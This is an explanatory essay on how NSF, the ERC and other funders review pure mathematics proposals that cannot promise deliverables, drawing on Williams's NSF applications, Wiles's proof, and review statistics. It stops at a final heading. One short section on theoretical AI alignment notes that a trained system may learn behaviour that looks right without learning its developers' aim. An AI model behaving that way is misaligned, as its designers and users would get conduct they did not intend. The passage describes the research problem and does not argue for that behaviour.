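# How funders of pure mathematics and theoretical physics judge proposals without deliverables

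## What a proposal for pure theory can and cannot promise

Pure mathematicians and theoretical physicists work mostly by argument and calculation, so they need little equipment. They ask for money mainly to fund time for research, through salaries, graduate students, visits to colleagues and terms without teaching. Public agencies and private foundations usually award this money after other experts in the field have read the applications. In much of science, those experts can assess a proposal by its deliverables, the stated outputs that a funder can later check, such as a dataset, a device or a test result. A mathematician can rarely offer any. She can name the theorem she hopes to prove, but she cannot say whether or when she will prove it.

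### Why nobody can schedule a proof

Each step of a proof must follow from the ones before it, and the mathematician's work is to find those steps. An engineer who plans a bridge knows most of the steps in advance and worries about cost and weather. A mathematician who could list the steps of a proof with dates would have nearly finished it. The statement to be proved may also be false, or true but beyond current methods. David Hilbert, a leading mathematician of the early twentieth century, never tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The science writer Singh, in *Who is Andrew Wiles*, quotes him as saying that he would first have needed three years of study, and that he did not have that long "to squander on a probable failure".

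The US National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency for basic research, accepts this up to a point. In its current call for mathematics, *MPS Mathematical Sciences Research Programs* (2026), it tells applicants that they need not promise a near-term product. It also lists measures of success, at least one of which every proposal should advance: publications, better results for students, the number of students and postdocs on the grant, datasets, and new techniques. A funder can count most of these, but none of them is a theorem, and a project could do well on several without making progress on its main question.

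NSF gives the applicant 15 pages to describe the project. It asks, among other general questions, how the applicant will know if the work has succeeded (Rider University, 2024). Harvard Department of Mathematics' *NSF Proposal Preparation*, a checklist for applicants, also lists the objectives and why they matter, how they relate to what the field already knows, and up to five pages on the results of earlier NSF grants. In practice, mathematicians describe a question, a reason to care about it, some partial results, an approach and their own earlier work. Reviewers then judge feasibility, or whether the proposed method could realistically reach the stated aim. They also treat what the applicant has already published, proved or led as evidence of what the applicant will do next.

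### One proposal, part by part

Most applications stay private, but Williams, a mathematician at the University of Texas at Dallas, has posted his on his web page with the reviews. The applications include six that NSF declined and the one it funded, *Combinatorics and Braid Varieties*, which he submitted in September 2022.

Its subject is algebraic combinatorics, which uses algebra to count discrete objects. Four points on a circle can be sorted into sets in 15 ways, and in 14 of them the sets do not cross when drawn as polygons. The counts for one point, two points and so on (1, 2, 5, 14, 42) are the Catalan numbers, and every finite group of symmetries that comes from reflections has its own Catalan number. Mathematicians knew that these numbers count the noncrossing objects, but only from checking the possible symmetry groups case by case. Galashin, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Rational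 Noncrossing Coxeter-Catalan Combinatorics*, replaced those checks with a single argument. Williams is one of the four authors, and they posted the preprint two months before he applied.

He opens the proposal with his method, which starts by counting the points of a geometric space in a number system with q elements. The count is a polynomial in q. Dividing it by the right power of (q − 1) and then setting q to 1 gives the number of combinatorial objects. His smallest example has (q − 1)³ + 2q(q − 1) points, which equals (q − 1)(q² + 1). Dividing by q − 1 and setting q to 1 gives 2. He writes out the two objects, which are both ways of striking one letter from the word *sss*. A reviewer can redo this calculation by hand in a minute and look up the general theorem in the preprint.

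Williams next describes problems about finite groups that he thinks he and his students can start on at once. For instance, he conjectures that a version of the counting formula holds for a wider family of symmetries, and he has computed both sides for one small group and found that they agree. A reviewer can check that computation and judge whether the tools he cites fit the problem, but the money is for finding out whether the conjecture holds in general.

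Williams rates his conjectures for certain infinite groups as harder. He has tested one of them by computer for four pairs of numbers, which is thin evidence but does rule out a careless guess. He cannot yet experiment with the most general groups because the software does not exist. He proposes to write it and points to similar code he wrote before. This software is about as close as he comes to a deliverable. The last mathematical part concerns a finer invariant of the same spaces, and he labels it speculative. It contains a worked example, a mention of his experience with related polynomials, and little else for a reviewer to test.

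Williams proposes problems ranging from ones he can almost certainly make progress on to ones he may never solve, and he gives no dates for results. The closing pages are the easiest to verify. They list six talks in nine years at a conference that accepts around 5% of submissions for talks, a previous NSF grant of $20,000 for a student conference, and the many students he has supervised.

NSF sent Williams three reviews. One reviewer cited particular theorems by number and explained why they were impressive. Another wrote that his recent success "lends a lot of plausibility" to the plan. The third, who gave the lowest rating (Good), named the topics in a single sentence and inferred from his track record that he would probably advance on several of them. According to the program officer, the NSF scientist who handled the application, the panel expected interesting results, but NSF (2023)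 records no forecast of which ones. Williams had asked for $458,824 and received $210,000 over three years.

NSF declined an earlier proposal by Williams (2018) on a related subject, *Geometry of Braid Groups in Combinatorics*. The panel liked the motivation and final goals, but NSF (2019) reported a recurring criticism that the proposal lacked specifics, above all on intermediate problems. One reviewer would have expected at least six or so partial results or special cases. These smaller problems seem to partly serve the purpose that deliverables serve elsewhere. A reviewer can judge whether each is sensible and within reach, and there will still be something to show if the main aim fails.

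Between the two applications, Williams had helped to solve two well-known open problems, and he faced different competition each time, so his award does not establish that a list of smaller problems wins grants. Luck may also have contributed. NSF declined his 2017 application although one reviewer had rated it Excellent, and he received five more refusals before the award.

Counting publications afterwards would not settle much either. The preprint behind the proposal, *Rational noncrossing Coxeter–Catalan combinatorics*, appeared in a journal in 2024, about two years after Williams and his co-authors posted it. By Williams's account, a monograph he wrote with two colleagues took about a decade to publish. It now counts among the outputs of the 2023 award, although he was giving talks on it in 2016.

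### Seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem

People who defend funding without deliverables usually cite Andrew Wiles. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2, and it went unproved for more than 350 years. In 1986 Kenneth Ribet showed that a counterexample would also disprove the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture, a statement about elliptic curves (the solutions of certain cubic equations). Proving enough of that conjecture would therefore prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles, already an expert on elliptic curves, started working on a proof when he heard about Ribet's result.

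Wiles kept his work quiet, though accounts differ on how many people he told. In the biography published for the Abel Prize (2016), his wife is the only person he confided in. The encyclopedia entry *Andrew J. Wiles* adds one trusted colleague. Science News' *Groups, Graphs, and Erdös Numbers* says he tried out ideas on a handful of experts, and stresses how heavily he relied on mathematicians who had worked on the problem before him. Although he was secretive, he probably did not work entirely alone.

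Wiles was also an established mathematician with a salary throughout the work. MacArthur Foundation's *Andrew J. Wiles* lists him on the Princeton faculty from 1982 and as Royal Society Research Professor at Oxford from 1988 to 1990. These institutions did not need to know what he was doing in his attic. His proof, published in 1995, credits an NSF grant in a footnote, but the footnote gives no dates, and the grant may have covered only part of the work. He also kept publishing on other problems, including a paper on representations attached to modular forms in 1988 and a proof of the Iwasawa conjecture for totally real fields, a major theorem in its own right, in 1990. A funder who checked on him that year would have seen a very productive number theorist, but no sign that he was working on Fermat's Last Theorem.

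Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at a conference in Cambridge in June 1993. Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke* (2015) recounts that reviewers then found a gap, which he did not repair until the autumn of 1994, with the help of his former student Richard Taylor. A funder whose contract set delivery for June 1993 would have paid for an incomplete proof.

Wiles's story shows that a mathematician can go seven years with nothing to show on his main question and still succeed, but not how often this happens. Few people write biographies of mathematicians who worked alone on a famous problem and failed, so we can't tell how many there are for each one who succeeded. The story also isn't evidence that a panel would have rejected Wiles, because he kept his plan from everyone who might have sat on one. Singh notes that mathematicians considered the Taniyama–Shimura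 conjecture impossible to prove, so Wiles's plan would have rated very poorly on feasibility, though his track record was superb. A funder who gave most weight to the plan might well have refused him, while one who gave most weight to his record would probably have funded him.

### Paying for a project, a person, or time and a place

A funder can decide in advance how much weight to give the plan and how much to give the applicant. A project grant pays for a described piece of research, so reviewers have to judge both. A person-based award goes to a researcher who may choose the research and change it later, so the plan matters less and reviewers rely almost entirely on the track record. A funder can also provide a salary, an office, good colleagues and few duties. Wiles's university posts came closest to that, although they included some teaching.

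One piece of research can draw on more than one of these. In *Univalent Foundations Project*, a public version of an NSF application, Voevodsky (2010) proposed to leave the kind of geometry that had made his name and build new foundations for mathematics, suited to computer-checked proofs. He had started learning the subject only around 2003, so his earlier theorems were weaker evidence that he would succeed than they would have been for a proposal in geometry. The grants database Grantome lists an NSF award that fits this plan, of $99,999 to the Institute for Advanced Study for 2011 to 2015. That is about $25,000 a year, far less than a professor's salary. The Institute already employed him as a permanent professor, and in 2012–13 it hosted a special year on the topic (Institute for Advanced Study, *Univalent Foundations and the Large-Scale Formalization of Mathematics*).

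Voevodsky's own start in research also owed something to a proposal. In *Univalent Foundations*, Voevodsky (2014) recalled that Alexander Grothendieck had sent a research programme to the CNRS, the French national research agency, in January 1984. Copies soon circulated, and Voevodsky, then a first-year student in Moscow, learned some French just to read it and began working on its ideas. In that case, the programme's questions were valuable to people who had no part in the grant.

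Four funders make these choices differently. NSF awards project grants in mathematics and expects to make 400 to 600 awards from $200 million under its current call. The European Research Council, the European Union's funder of basic research, gives large grants to individual researchers for projects of their own design. The Simons Foundation, a private foundation in New York, gave Investigator awards that supported theorists for several years without tying them to a project. The Institute for Advanced Study, in Princeton, New Jersey, appoints permanent professors and invites visiting members, and both are free to work on what they like.

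### The same difficulty in AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Developers train a system partly by rewarding behaviour that looks right to them, and the system may learn that behaviour without learning the aim the developers intended. Many researchers study this problem through experiments, but theoretical alignment research relies mainly or entirely on definitions, arguments and proofs. A theorist might try to define exactly what it means for a system to accept correction from people, then prove that systems of a certain design will accept it.

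Someone who funds this work is in much the same position as the panel that read Williams's proposal. The applicant cannot say when they will find the right definition, or whether one exists. The funder can ask for a clear question, a reason it matters, some partial results, a line of attack and a track record. Even then, a correct proof about alignment may rest on a definition that misses the real problem.

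## How an NSF mathematics panel ranks proposals

The three reviewers who read Williams's proposal and the panel that discussed it only advised NSF on whether to fund it. NSF staff make the decision, according to *Merit Review Facts*, an older NSF page for applicants. Program officers compare the experts' opinions of each application and recommend which ones to fund.

The fullest public account of how NSF panels rank mathematics proposals is the *Report of the 2020 Committee of Visitors* (2020). Every few years, NSF invites a committee of outside experts to read its files. In September 2020, 36 visitors met online for four days to discuss decisions that the Division of Mathematical Sciences had made in fiscal years 2016 to 2019. The report describes practice in those years, and NSF has changed several rules since.

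### From submission to the panel

A mathematician applies through her university to one of NSF's mathematics programs, such as topology or combinatorics. A program officer checks that the application is complete, and can return it without review if it isn't. The officer then looks for reviewers. In the years the visitors examined, about 30 officers handled roughly 3,000 proposals a year, or around 100 each.

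Most proposals went to a panel of 10 to 20 experts. Officers had trouble filling these panels because many mathematicians declined. If nobody on the panel knew a subject well enough, the officer could ask another expert to review the proposal. Panellists with a conflict of interest on a proposal left the room while the others discussed it. In a small field, this rule can exclude every expert in the proposal's sub-discipline. NSF's visitors found rare cases of this and thought the officer should then get at least one outside review in time for the panel to see it.

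At least three people reviewed each proposal in writing before the panel met and rated it on a scale from Excellent to Poor. Not every panellist read every proposal, so some relied on what the assigned reviewers told them.

### Two criteria for a theorem nobody has proved

NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions* defines the two criteria that reviewers apply. Intellectual merit is the potential to advance knowledge, and broader impacts are the potential to benefit society and contribute to specific outcomes. For both criteria, NSF asks reviewers to consider how much the work could advance knowledge or benefit society, and whether it explores creative, original or potentially transformative ideas. Reviewers also consider whether the plan is well reasoned and includes a way to assess success, how well qualified the people are, and whether they have the resources they need.

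When a proposal concerns an unproved theorem, a reviewer can answer the first question only by asking what mathematicians would learn if somebody proved it. Specialists can often judge this well because other results may already depend on the conjecture. After Ribet's work in 1986, for example, number theorists knew that a proof of the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture would also prove Fermat's Last Theorem. But a panel could not have used that knowledge to judge whether Wiles was likely to find a proof.

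The question about the plan is harder to answer because reviewers have no proof to check yet, only the kind of partial evidence that Williams offered. NSF's visitors found that many reviewers wrote only that the plan was "somewhat vague", which gave the applicant nothing to fix. Others criticised the details so closely that they seemed to expect a proof of the conjecture. The easiest way to satisfy such a reviewer is to propose a theorem that one has nearly proved already, and the visitors worried that this criticism would push applicants to "play it safe".

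The question about qualifications lets in the applicant's track record, and the visitors found that assessments of intellectual merit often took it into account.

Broader impacts pose a different problem, because mathematics rarely benefits society within the term of a grant. The visitors' example of quick success is compressed sensing, a way to reconstruct an image from few measurements, which David Donoho helped to develop. It took ten years to get from mathematics journals to approved medical scanners. A reviewer can't forecast anything like that from a three-year proposal about braid groups, so applicants mostly write about students, teaching and outreach. The visitors praised Ryan Hynd of the University of Pennsylvania, who used an early-career grant to help a Philadelphia high school teach mathematical modelling. He also started a program that pays for two years of master's study to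 prepare students for a doctorate.

The broader impacts are the part of a mathematics proposal that comes closest to promising deliverables, because a funder can check whether a school got its classes and whether students got their degrees. But they seem to count for less than intellectual merit. Some panellists based their decisions on intellectual merit even when the broader impacts were lacking, and some reviewers gave credit for things that any professor has to do anyway. In a survey of NSF staff reported by the National Science Board (2025), NSF's governing body, 61% of respondents said they gave more weight to intellectual merit, and about a third weighed the two equally. The survey covered NSF staff in general, so the figures for mathematics may differ.

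### Sorting proposals with the same grades

The panel discusses the proposals and ranks them, usually by sorting them into groups from highly recommended to not recommended. In computational mathematics, the panel used a simpler method. It skipped any proposal without at least one Very Good rating and sorted the rest into competitive and not competitive. Panels also agree on a written summary of each discussion, which goes to the applicant with the reviews.

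One reviewer may rate a proposal Very Good when another would rate it Excellent. NSF's visitors thought that panels often resolved these differences, and those who read the algebra and combinatorics files found the panel summaries generally better than the individual reviews. They had less confidence in the grades, which bunched near the top.

This bunching can leave proposals tied at the cut-off. Suppose 30 proposals compete for nine awards, and each has three reviewers who give either Excellent or Very Good. Only four combinations of grades are possible, so the cut-off will very likely fall among proposals with identical grades, and the panel must separate them in some other way. The visitors saw proposals with several Excellent or Very Good ratings turned down. They believed that panellists largely agreed on the best proposals, but that subjective judgement could decide cases near the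 cut-off.

As remedies, they suggested numerical ratings and the algorithms that computer science conferences use to rank all the papers when each reviewer has read only some of them. In NSF's *Response of Division of Mathematical Sciences to the 2020 Committee of Visitors*, the division answered that NSF's policy office controls the rating scale and promised to forward the suggestion of numerical ratings. Williams's reviewers were still using the verbal grades in 2023.

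### Equalization and the award

A program with many applications needs several panels, and each produces its own ranking. Panelists may not have read the proposals that went to other panels, so the lists can't simply be merged. The program officers compare proposals across panels at a meeting they call equalization and decide on a set of awards for the program.

Besides the panel's ranking, NSF program officers consider the balance between subfields, between regions and types of university, and between new and established researchers. They can also ask another program to share the cost of a proposal. NSF allows them to favour a risky project that might transform a field, or to build up a promising new area. A proposal can therefore win an award ahead of one that a panel preferred.

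NSF's visitors liked equalization. They reported that a "savvy program officer" had sometimes used it to help an applicant from an underrepresented group whom the reviewers had underrated. They found the minutes of the meetings useful but complained that the reasons for particular decisions were often missing. The visitors who read the analysis and statistics files noted that an earlier committee had raised this in 2013. Outsiders would most want to check these records, because an applicant near the cut-off may win or lose at this meeting, yet they were the thinnest. NSF's mathematics division replied that it would review the process and look into formal guiding principles. It added that officers already explained these decisions in the file on each proposal.

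After equalization, the program officer writes a recommendation, and the division director has to agree to it. A grants officer then checks the business and financial side before NSF issues the award. NSF's slides for applicants give a timeline of six months from receipt of the proposal to the director's agreement, and another 30 days for the paperwork.

Rejected applicants can revise their proposals and try again. NSF's *Merit Review*, another older page, gives an agency-wide average of 2.3 proposals per award, and Williams needed seven. New reviewers judge the revised proposal, and they may want different things than the previous reviewers did. The visitors suggested that applicants add a page on how they had answered earlier criticism. The division replied that applicants could already do so, but that it could not show the old reviews to the new panel, which makes such a page hard to verify.

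### Famous applicants and a proposed test

The visitors also found a few proposals that panels had highly recommended even though reviewers had described them as "very poorly written" or as containing mistakes, apparently because of the applicant's prior record alone. The visitors called this unfair to junior researchers, who would probably have been turned down for the same text. A second group of visitors, who read files in other fields, reported that reviewers sometimes let an applicant's status make up for weaknesses in the proposal.

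NSF's visitors drew this conclusion from written files, without watching the panels, and gave no count beyond "a few". The panels might also have been right, because a careless plan from somebody who has proved several hard theorems may be a better bet than a careful plan from somebody who has proved none. That depends on how well past success predicts future success, which the visitors did not examine.

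Senior mathematicians did not get most of the money either. One visitor looked at the 20 top-ranked proposals from two panels and found that most came from people within ten years of their doctorate, and only four or five from people at least fifteen years past it. Researchers whom NSF had supported for several rounds often lost to strong applicants who had never had a grant. A long career does not guarantee funding, though great eminence may still get a bad proposal funded.

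The visitors who reported the badly written proposals suggested that NSF check its panels by giving the same set of proposals to two separate panels and comparing the results. If each panel picked 30% of the proposals at random, the second would pick about 30% of the first panel's choices. If the two panels agreed perfectly, it would pick all of them. The actual overlap would show how much an applicant's success depends on which panel she gets.

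NSF does not seem to have run this test. The idea appeared in one subcommittee's detailed comments but was not among the committee's six main recommendations. The division's reply covers only those six and mentions neither the test nor the finding about prior records. NSF's later rules and its current call for mathematics proposals contain no sign of a second panel for this purpose.

The closest evidence in the visitors' report on how much panels disagree comes from a few joint programs, including one on the design of new materials, where two panels assessed the same proposals. In many cases they came to very different conclusions. But the panels had different expertise, and the visitors considered the disagreement appropriate, so we can't infer from it how much two panels of topologists would differ. Some visitors also noticed that proposals reviewed by more than one panel seemed to win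 funding less often. Program officers explained that they often sent a proposal to a second panel because the first had scored it badly and they hoped to rescue it.

### What the grant pays for

An American university usually pays a professor for nine months of the year. An NSF grant in mathematics typically covers up to two months of summer salary, some support for graduate students, and money for travel and visitors. A professor whose proposal fails therefore keeps her job and can continue her research, though with less time and perhaps without a student. The panel's decision matters more to students and postdocs, who may depend on the grant for their whole income.

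Because the university carries the main cost, the grants can be small. NSF's *Annual Update to 2007 Committee of Visitors Report* (2008) put the median research award in mathematics at $61,800 a year, and Williams's 2023 award was $70,000 a year. That pays for little besides summer salary. According to NSF (2020), the mathematics division spent an extra $10 million on graduate students in fiscal 2019 and supported 350 more of them, or nearly $29,000 for each. One student at that rate would take about 40% of Williams's yearly award. The 2020 Committee of Visitors complained that grants in some programs were too small to support students and postdocs fully, and that postdocs made up only 6% of the people the division paid for.

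Officers kept the number of grants up partly by cutting budgets. In most of the mathematics programs, the median applicant who won a grant got between 62% and 75% of the amount requested. In statistics the median was 50%, apparently because the officers wanted to fund as large a share of proposals as other programs did. Williams got 46%. A cut that size could ruin an experiment that needs a particular instrument, but a theorist can take on fewer students or give up some summer salary and still work on the same problem. An officer can therefore give smaller grants to more theorists without obviously ruining any project.

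This may be changing. NSF's current call (NSF 26-520, August 2026) offers $200 million for an expected 400 to 600 awards, an average of between $333,000 and $500,000 each. Over three years, that is $111,000 to $167,000 a year, well above what Williams received. The average is a poor guide to what one mathematician will get, because it includes large grants for research groups and training as well as small ones for conferences. Still, NSF now encourages requests for up to five years of support where the research would benefit. In a memo, *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), it also ordered staff to end local policies of cutting every budget to fund more proposals. Both changes favour fewer and larger grants.

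A longer grant should suit work that nobody can schedule, but NSF warns in the call that its awards may include "termination for convenience" provisions, which would let the government end a grant even if the mathematician had done nothing wrong. A five-year grant is less useful for a slow problem if the funder can end it in the second year.

The call's list of measures of success probably constrains applicants less than it appears to, because reviewers still judge by the two usual criteria and don't score the list separately. The measures may matter more afterwards, when the project's lead researcher must file annual reports and a public summary. NSF also encourages mathematicians, where it suits their work, to write theorems and definitions in a form that computers can check, and to contribute to shared libraries and benchmarks. Applicants who propose such work would be offering real deliverables,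 since a funder can easily check whether someone has built a library.

### Fewer reviewers and less discussion

In December 2025 NSF relaxed the review process that the visitors had described. It had just lost 43 days to a government shutdown and had fewer staff, a backlog of proposals and a budget to commit by the end of September 2026. NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) lowers the minimum to two reviewers. Staff rules had required three unless an officer justified an exception. According to the notice, NSF's own staff can do one of the reviews, but the wording it adds to the guide does not clearly limit them to one.

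The memo to staff is stricter, allowing an internal review to replace an outside one only in "rare circumstances", when the officer has tried and failed to get two outside reviews. But officers may now recommend an award without a panel discussion if they think the written reviews support it well enough. They could already decline low-scoring proposals that way. Panellists can no longer insist on discussing a proposal that the officer has set aside, and most panel summaries should be three to five sentences long. The public notice doesn't cover panel discussions or summaries, but COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*, from an association of social scientists, lists optional panels among the rules that took effect in mid-December.

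The call for mathematics proposals allows officers to use a panel, outside reviewers working alone, or an internal review. NSF still expects three or more outside experts to read most proposals, so many mathematicians may notice little difference in the number of reviews.

Losing the discussion could matter more. It leaves panels more time for difficult proposals, and it should do little harm to the strongest ones if the 2020 visitors were right that panellists mostly agreed about them. But discussion also let a panel correct for a harsh or generous reviewer. An officer who skips it has to make that correction alone, possibly from only two reviews. The visitors had also asked for fuller explanations of decisions, and a five-sentence summary can't explain much to an applicant.

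In advice to its researchers, Monmouth University expects that with fewer reviewers, clarity and fit with the program will count for more than speculative potential. It offers no data, but the worry is reasonable for theorists, because if one of two reviewers dislikes a speculative idea, half of the outside opinion is against it.

NSF will not save much on panellists' fees. According to PolicyRisk's *Math Sciences Review Panel Gets Predictable Renewal* (2026), a summary of a government notice, the mathematics panels have an annual budget of $871,402 and expect to recommend $331 million in grants. The panels cost less than 0.3% of the money they help to distribute. That figure excludes the pay of NSF's own staff, whose time was in short supply, and the weeks applicants spend writing proposals.

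In July 2026 NSF proposed replacing its whole guide to proposals and awards (Cobb, 2026, *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG*). In May the White House budget office had proposed that political appointees check research grants against the president's priorities. *Trump taglia i finanziamenti alla ricerca di base*, an Italian news report in Galileo, gave 1 October as the expected starting date. Under such a rule, a proposal could satisfy the reviewers, the panel and the program officer and still be rejected for reasons unrelated to its mathematics.

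Applicants are also less likely to be funded than they were when the visitors wrote. The success rate in mathematics reached 35% in fiscal 2007 and was around 30% between 2016 and 2019. In fiscal 2024, NSF funded 650 of the 2,533 mathematics proposals it decided on, or 26%, compared with 45% in physics.

Since then, NSF has made far fewer new awards. *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese news report on an analysis by the journal *Nature*, put the expected total for fiscal 2026 at about 6,100 across the agency, 46% below the 2021–2024 average. This was mainly because $1 billion of the budget had gone into a central account that the core programs could not use. NSF had also largely switched from yearly instalments to paying for each grant in full at the start. A three-year grant of $210,000 then takes $210,000 from the first year's budget instead of $70,000, which leaves less for other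 new grants that year.

Zhang (2026), in *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF*, reported that physics had a smaller drop than other fields in the directorate that includes mathematics. If NSF makes 400 to 600 awards under its new call and receives as many proposals as it decided on in 2024, 16% to 24% of applicants will succeed. This estimate is rough because the call doesn't cover every mathematics grant and the money still depends on Congress.

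## How the European Research Council separates the idea from its feasibility

The European Research Council (ERC) reviews proposals in two steps, whereas an NSF reviewer gets the whole proposal at once and weighs the question, the plan and the applicant together. At the ERC, a panel first decides which ideas are worth pursuing, and reviewers then examine in detail how the applicants would pursue them. Since the 2026 calls, the ERC has also told its panels to leave feasibility out of the first step.

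The ERC tried a stricter separation of idea and feasibility in its first call, in 2007. Applicants sent eight pages, and shortlisted applicants then wrote a full proposal of sixteen. 9,167 people applied, 559 reached the second stage and 299 won grants, according to *Changes to the ERC evaluation procedures* by Maria Leptin, who became the ERC's president in 2021. The wait between the stages slowed decisions, so since 2008 applicants have submitted everything together and the panel has read it in two steps.

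### Two readings of one application

The applicant picks one of the ERC's subject panels, which include PE1 for mathematics and PE2 for fundamental physics, and writes a scientific proposal in two parts. Part I covers the state of knowledge, the question, the objectives and the overall approach in up to five pages. At step 1 of the evaluation, the panel reads only Part I and up to four pages of CV and track record, where the applicant can list ten papers or other outputs and explain why they matter.

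In its 2027 work programme, the ERC gives reviewers two questions about the project at this step. One is how far the research addresses important scientific questions. The other covers how ambitious the objectives are, whether the project will advance the frontier of knowledge, and whether the approach is scientifically convincing. Three more questions concern the applicant's ability to do ground-breaking research, originality, and expertise to carry out the project.

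Outside specialists usually join only at step 2, so the first readers may know little about the applicant's field. For the 2025 Starting Grants, ERC (2025) listed 15 members on its mathematics panel, who had to cover everything from logic to statistics. Kainz-Fernández de la Reguera (2025), who coordinates one of the ERC's yearly calls, advises applicants to write Part I for generalists.

The panel then ranks the proposals and gives each one an A, B or C. Up to 44 proposals with an A go on to step 2, so a proposal can get an A and still not advance if there are no places left.

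At step 2, the panel and the outside referees read the whole application. Part II has up to seven pages on the methods, the work plan, and the risks and what the applicant would do about them. A separate section sets out the budget. Reviewers answer the earlier questions again, and now also judge whether the methods suit the goals and whether the timescales and resources are adequate and well justified. The applicant also gives a talk of 5 to 10 minutes and takes questions for another 15 to 20. A panel member can then ask a mathematician why she expects a particular step of the argument to work, which a reviewer with only a written proposal can't do.

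Proposals that get an A at this step are good enough to fund, and the ERC pays for them in order of rank until the money runs out. In its annual report for 2025, the ERC complains that it lacks the budget to fund 40% of its top-rated applications.

Most applicants fail at step 1. In the 2026 Starting Grants, ERC (2026) counted 1,971 applications to its eleven panels in the physical sciences and engineering, a group that includes mathematics. Each panel could send at most 44 applications to step 2, or 484 in total, so at least three-quarters of the applicants wrote a Part II that no reviewer assessed. The panels funded 169 applications, at least a third of those that reached step 2.

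### Why feasibility left step 1

Until the 2025 calls, panels at step 1 had to judge from a five-page synopsis both how ground-breaking and how feasible a project was. The detailed methods were in a separate fourteen-page part that they read only at step 2. Panel members told the ERC that they could not comment on feasibility without the methods. Leptin adds that discussing feasibility often made panels too conservative, so they risked rejecting the bold proposals the ERC most wanted to fund.

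The ERC surveyed everyone who had served on a panel between 2020 and 2023. Most opposed showing panels the methods from the start, as many already struggled to read five pages from every applicant. The ERC kept the proposal in two parts but changed what each should show. Part I should now show whether the applicant has "a great idea that would be worth pursuing", and Part II whether she can realistically pursue it as proposed. The ERC also halved Part II, from fourteen pages to seven. Part I stayed at five pages. Some panel members wanted to cut it to two, but others feared that more unrealistic proposals would then reach the second step of the evaluation.

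Some panel members raised the same objection to dropping feasibility. "Anybody can come up with an interesting and important problem", they argued, but not everybody can find a good way to solve it, so panels would spend step 2 on projects that could never work. Leptin concedes that this could happen. She gives the example of a mathematician who promises to prove one of the most famous unproved theorems but doesn't say how. Nobody could dispute that the question is important, so a panel that considered only importance would have to let the proposal through.

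Leptin replies that the approach still counts at step 1. A good idea is often a way to solve a known problem, and Part I has to outline it. She wants panels to leave the details for later, such as whether a survey contains the right questions or whether a ship is available for an expedition. The step 1 question about whether the approach is convincing is consistent with her reply, and a panel could reject Leptin's mathematician on that question alone.

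In mathematics, though, this separates the idea from its feasibility less clearly than it does in other fields. An oceanographer with a convincing approach can still fail because she can't get a ship, but mathematicians rarely depend on such resources. When reviewers doubt a mathematics proposal, they usually doubt that the approach will lead to a proof, which is a doubt about both the approach and its feasibility. A cautious panel could therefore keep rejecting ambitious mathematics at step 1 and just give a different reason.

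If Williams had submitted his NSF proposal to the ERC, he might have put his conjectures and his method of counting points in Part I. Part II would have had room for the software he planned to write, the easier problems his students could start on, and the four pairs of numbers on which he had tested one of the harder conjectures. The step 1 panel could then have liked the conjecture without worrying about how little he had tested it. But the ERC also tells applicants to put all essential information in Part I, so a sensible applicant would probably put her best partial results there, and the panel would again be judging feasibility.

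At Step 2, reviewers ask whether the timescales are adequate, which again raises the difficulty of scheduling a proof. A mathematician can give dates for visits, students' projects and perhaps some intermediate problems. The section on risks may suit her better, because she can say there which special cases she would try if she couldn't prove the main conjecture. The NSF panel that rejected Williams's 2018 proposal had wanted roughly this.

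### When a panel has to discuss a proposal

Before the panel meets at step 1, each reader marks the research project from 1 to 5, where 1 means non-competitive, 2 good, 3 very good, 4 excellent and 5 outstanding. To save time, the ERC has cut the usual number of readers from four to three, the legal minimum. Some panel chairs were uneasy about this, but according to the ERC, panels used to handle 50 to 150 applications each and some now get more than 250. In a panel of 15 members with 250 applications, the change lowers the average load from about 67 proposals per member to 50. Reviewers told Science|Business that they felt the strain but could still cope.

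Panels also used to discuss every proposal at the meeting. Now they only have to discuss those with at least one mark above 3.5. Leptin explains the rule with two proposals that both average 3.5. The first gets 3.5 from all three readers. None of them thought it excellent, and each probably liked other proposals better, so the panel can skip it. The second gets 4, 4.5 and 2. Two readers thought it at least excellent and the third disliked it, so the panel must discuss it.

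A rule based on averages would treat these two proposals alike. Leptin mentions a view that proposals with divided marks are more likely to lead to breakthroughs, but she cites no evidence for it. Pure mathematics panels have a simpler reason to discuss such proposals, because one of the three readers may understand the subject much better than the others. If so, the panel needs to find out whether that reader gave the 4.5 or the 2.

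The ERC doesn't adjust marks for harsh or generous reviewers. Leptin argues that this is unnecessary because the marks only show whether a reviewer wants to discuss a proposal, and reviewers know what effect a 3.5 will have. Any panel member can also ask to discuss a proposal that fell below the cutoff for discussion.

The ERC based the cut-off on past decisions. It first looked at proposals with no mark above 3, about 15% of all applications, and found that essentially none had won funding. It then tried 3.5. Of 23,459 proposals from 2021 to 2024, only 34 reached step 2 without a mark above 3.5, and none of those won a grant. The ERC expects the new rule to cut panel discussions by about 30%. If a similar share of the 2021 to 2024 proposals had no mark above 3.5, there were about 7,000 of them, and about one in 200 reached step 2.

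This is good evidence that a compulsory discussion almost never rescued a proposal that every reader was lukewarm about. It doesn't show whether the readers were right, because members of the same panels gave the marks and made the decisions, and nobody knows what the rejected applicants would have proved with the money.

The old figures may also understate how many proposals will now go undiscussed, because most proposals then had four readers and so four chances of a high mark. Suppose 30% of proposals got no high mark from four readers. If readers marked independently, about 40% would get none from three. In practice readers agree to some extent, so the increase should be smaller, and ERC's forecast may already allow for it. Bold proposals may also get higher marks, since panels no longer judge feasibility at this step.

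A low grade can also bar an applicant from later calls. Under the 2027 rules, people who got a B or C at step 1 of the 2026 Starting, Consolidator or Advanced calls can't apply for any of these grants in 2027. Neither can those who got a C in 2025. In 2026 the ERC announced longer bans, but Delta's *No stricter rules for European research grant applications* reports that the ERC largely dropped them after strong criticism. A mathematician who got a B every time could still apply only every second year. At that pace, Williams's seventh NSF application, which succeeded, would have come twelve years after his first.

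Reapplying seems worthwhile. According to Kainz-Fernández de la Reguera, resubmitted proposals succeed about 1.5 times as often. This may be partly because the applicants who reapply were stronger to begin with, and because the bans keep out those with the lowest grades.

### What ERC asks about risk

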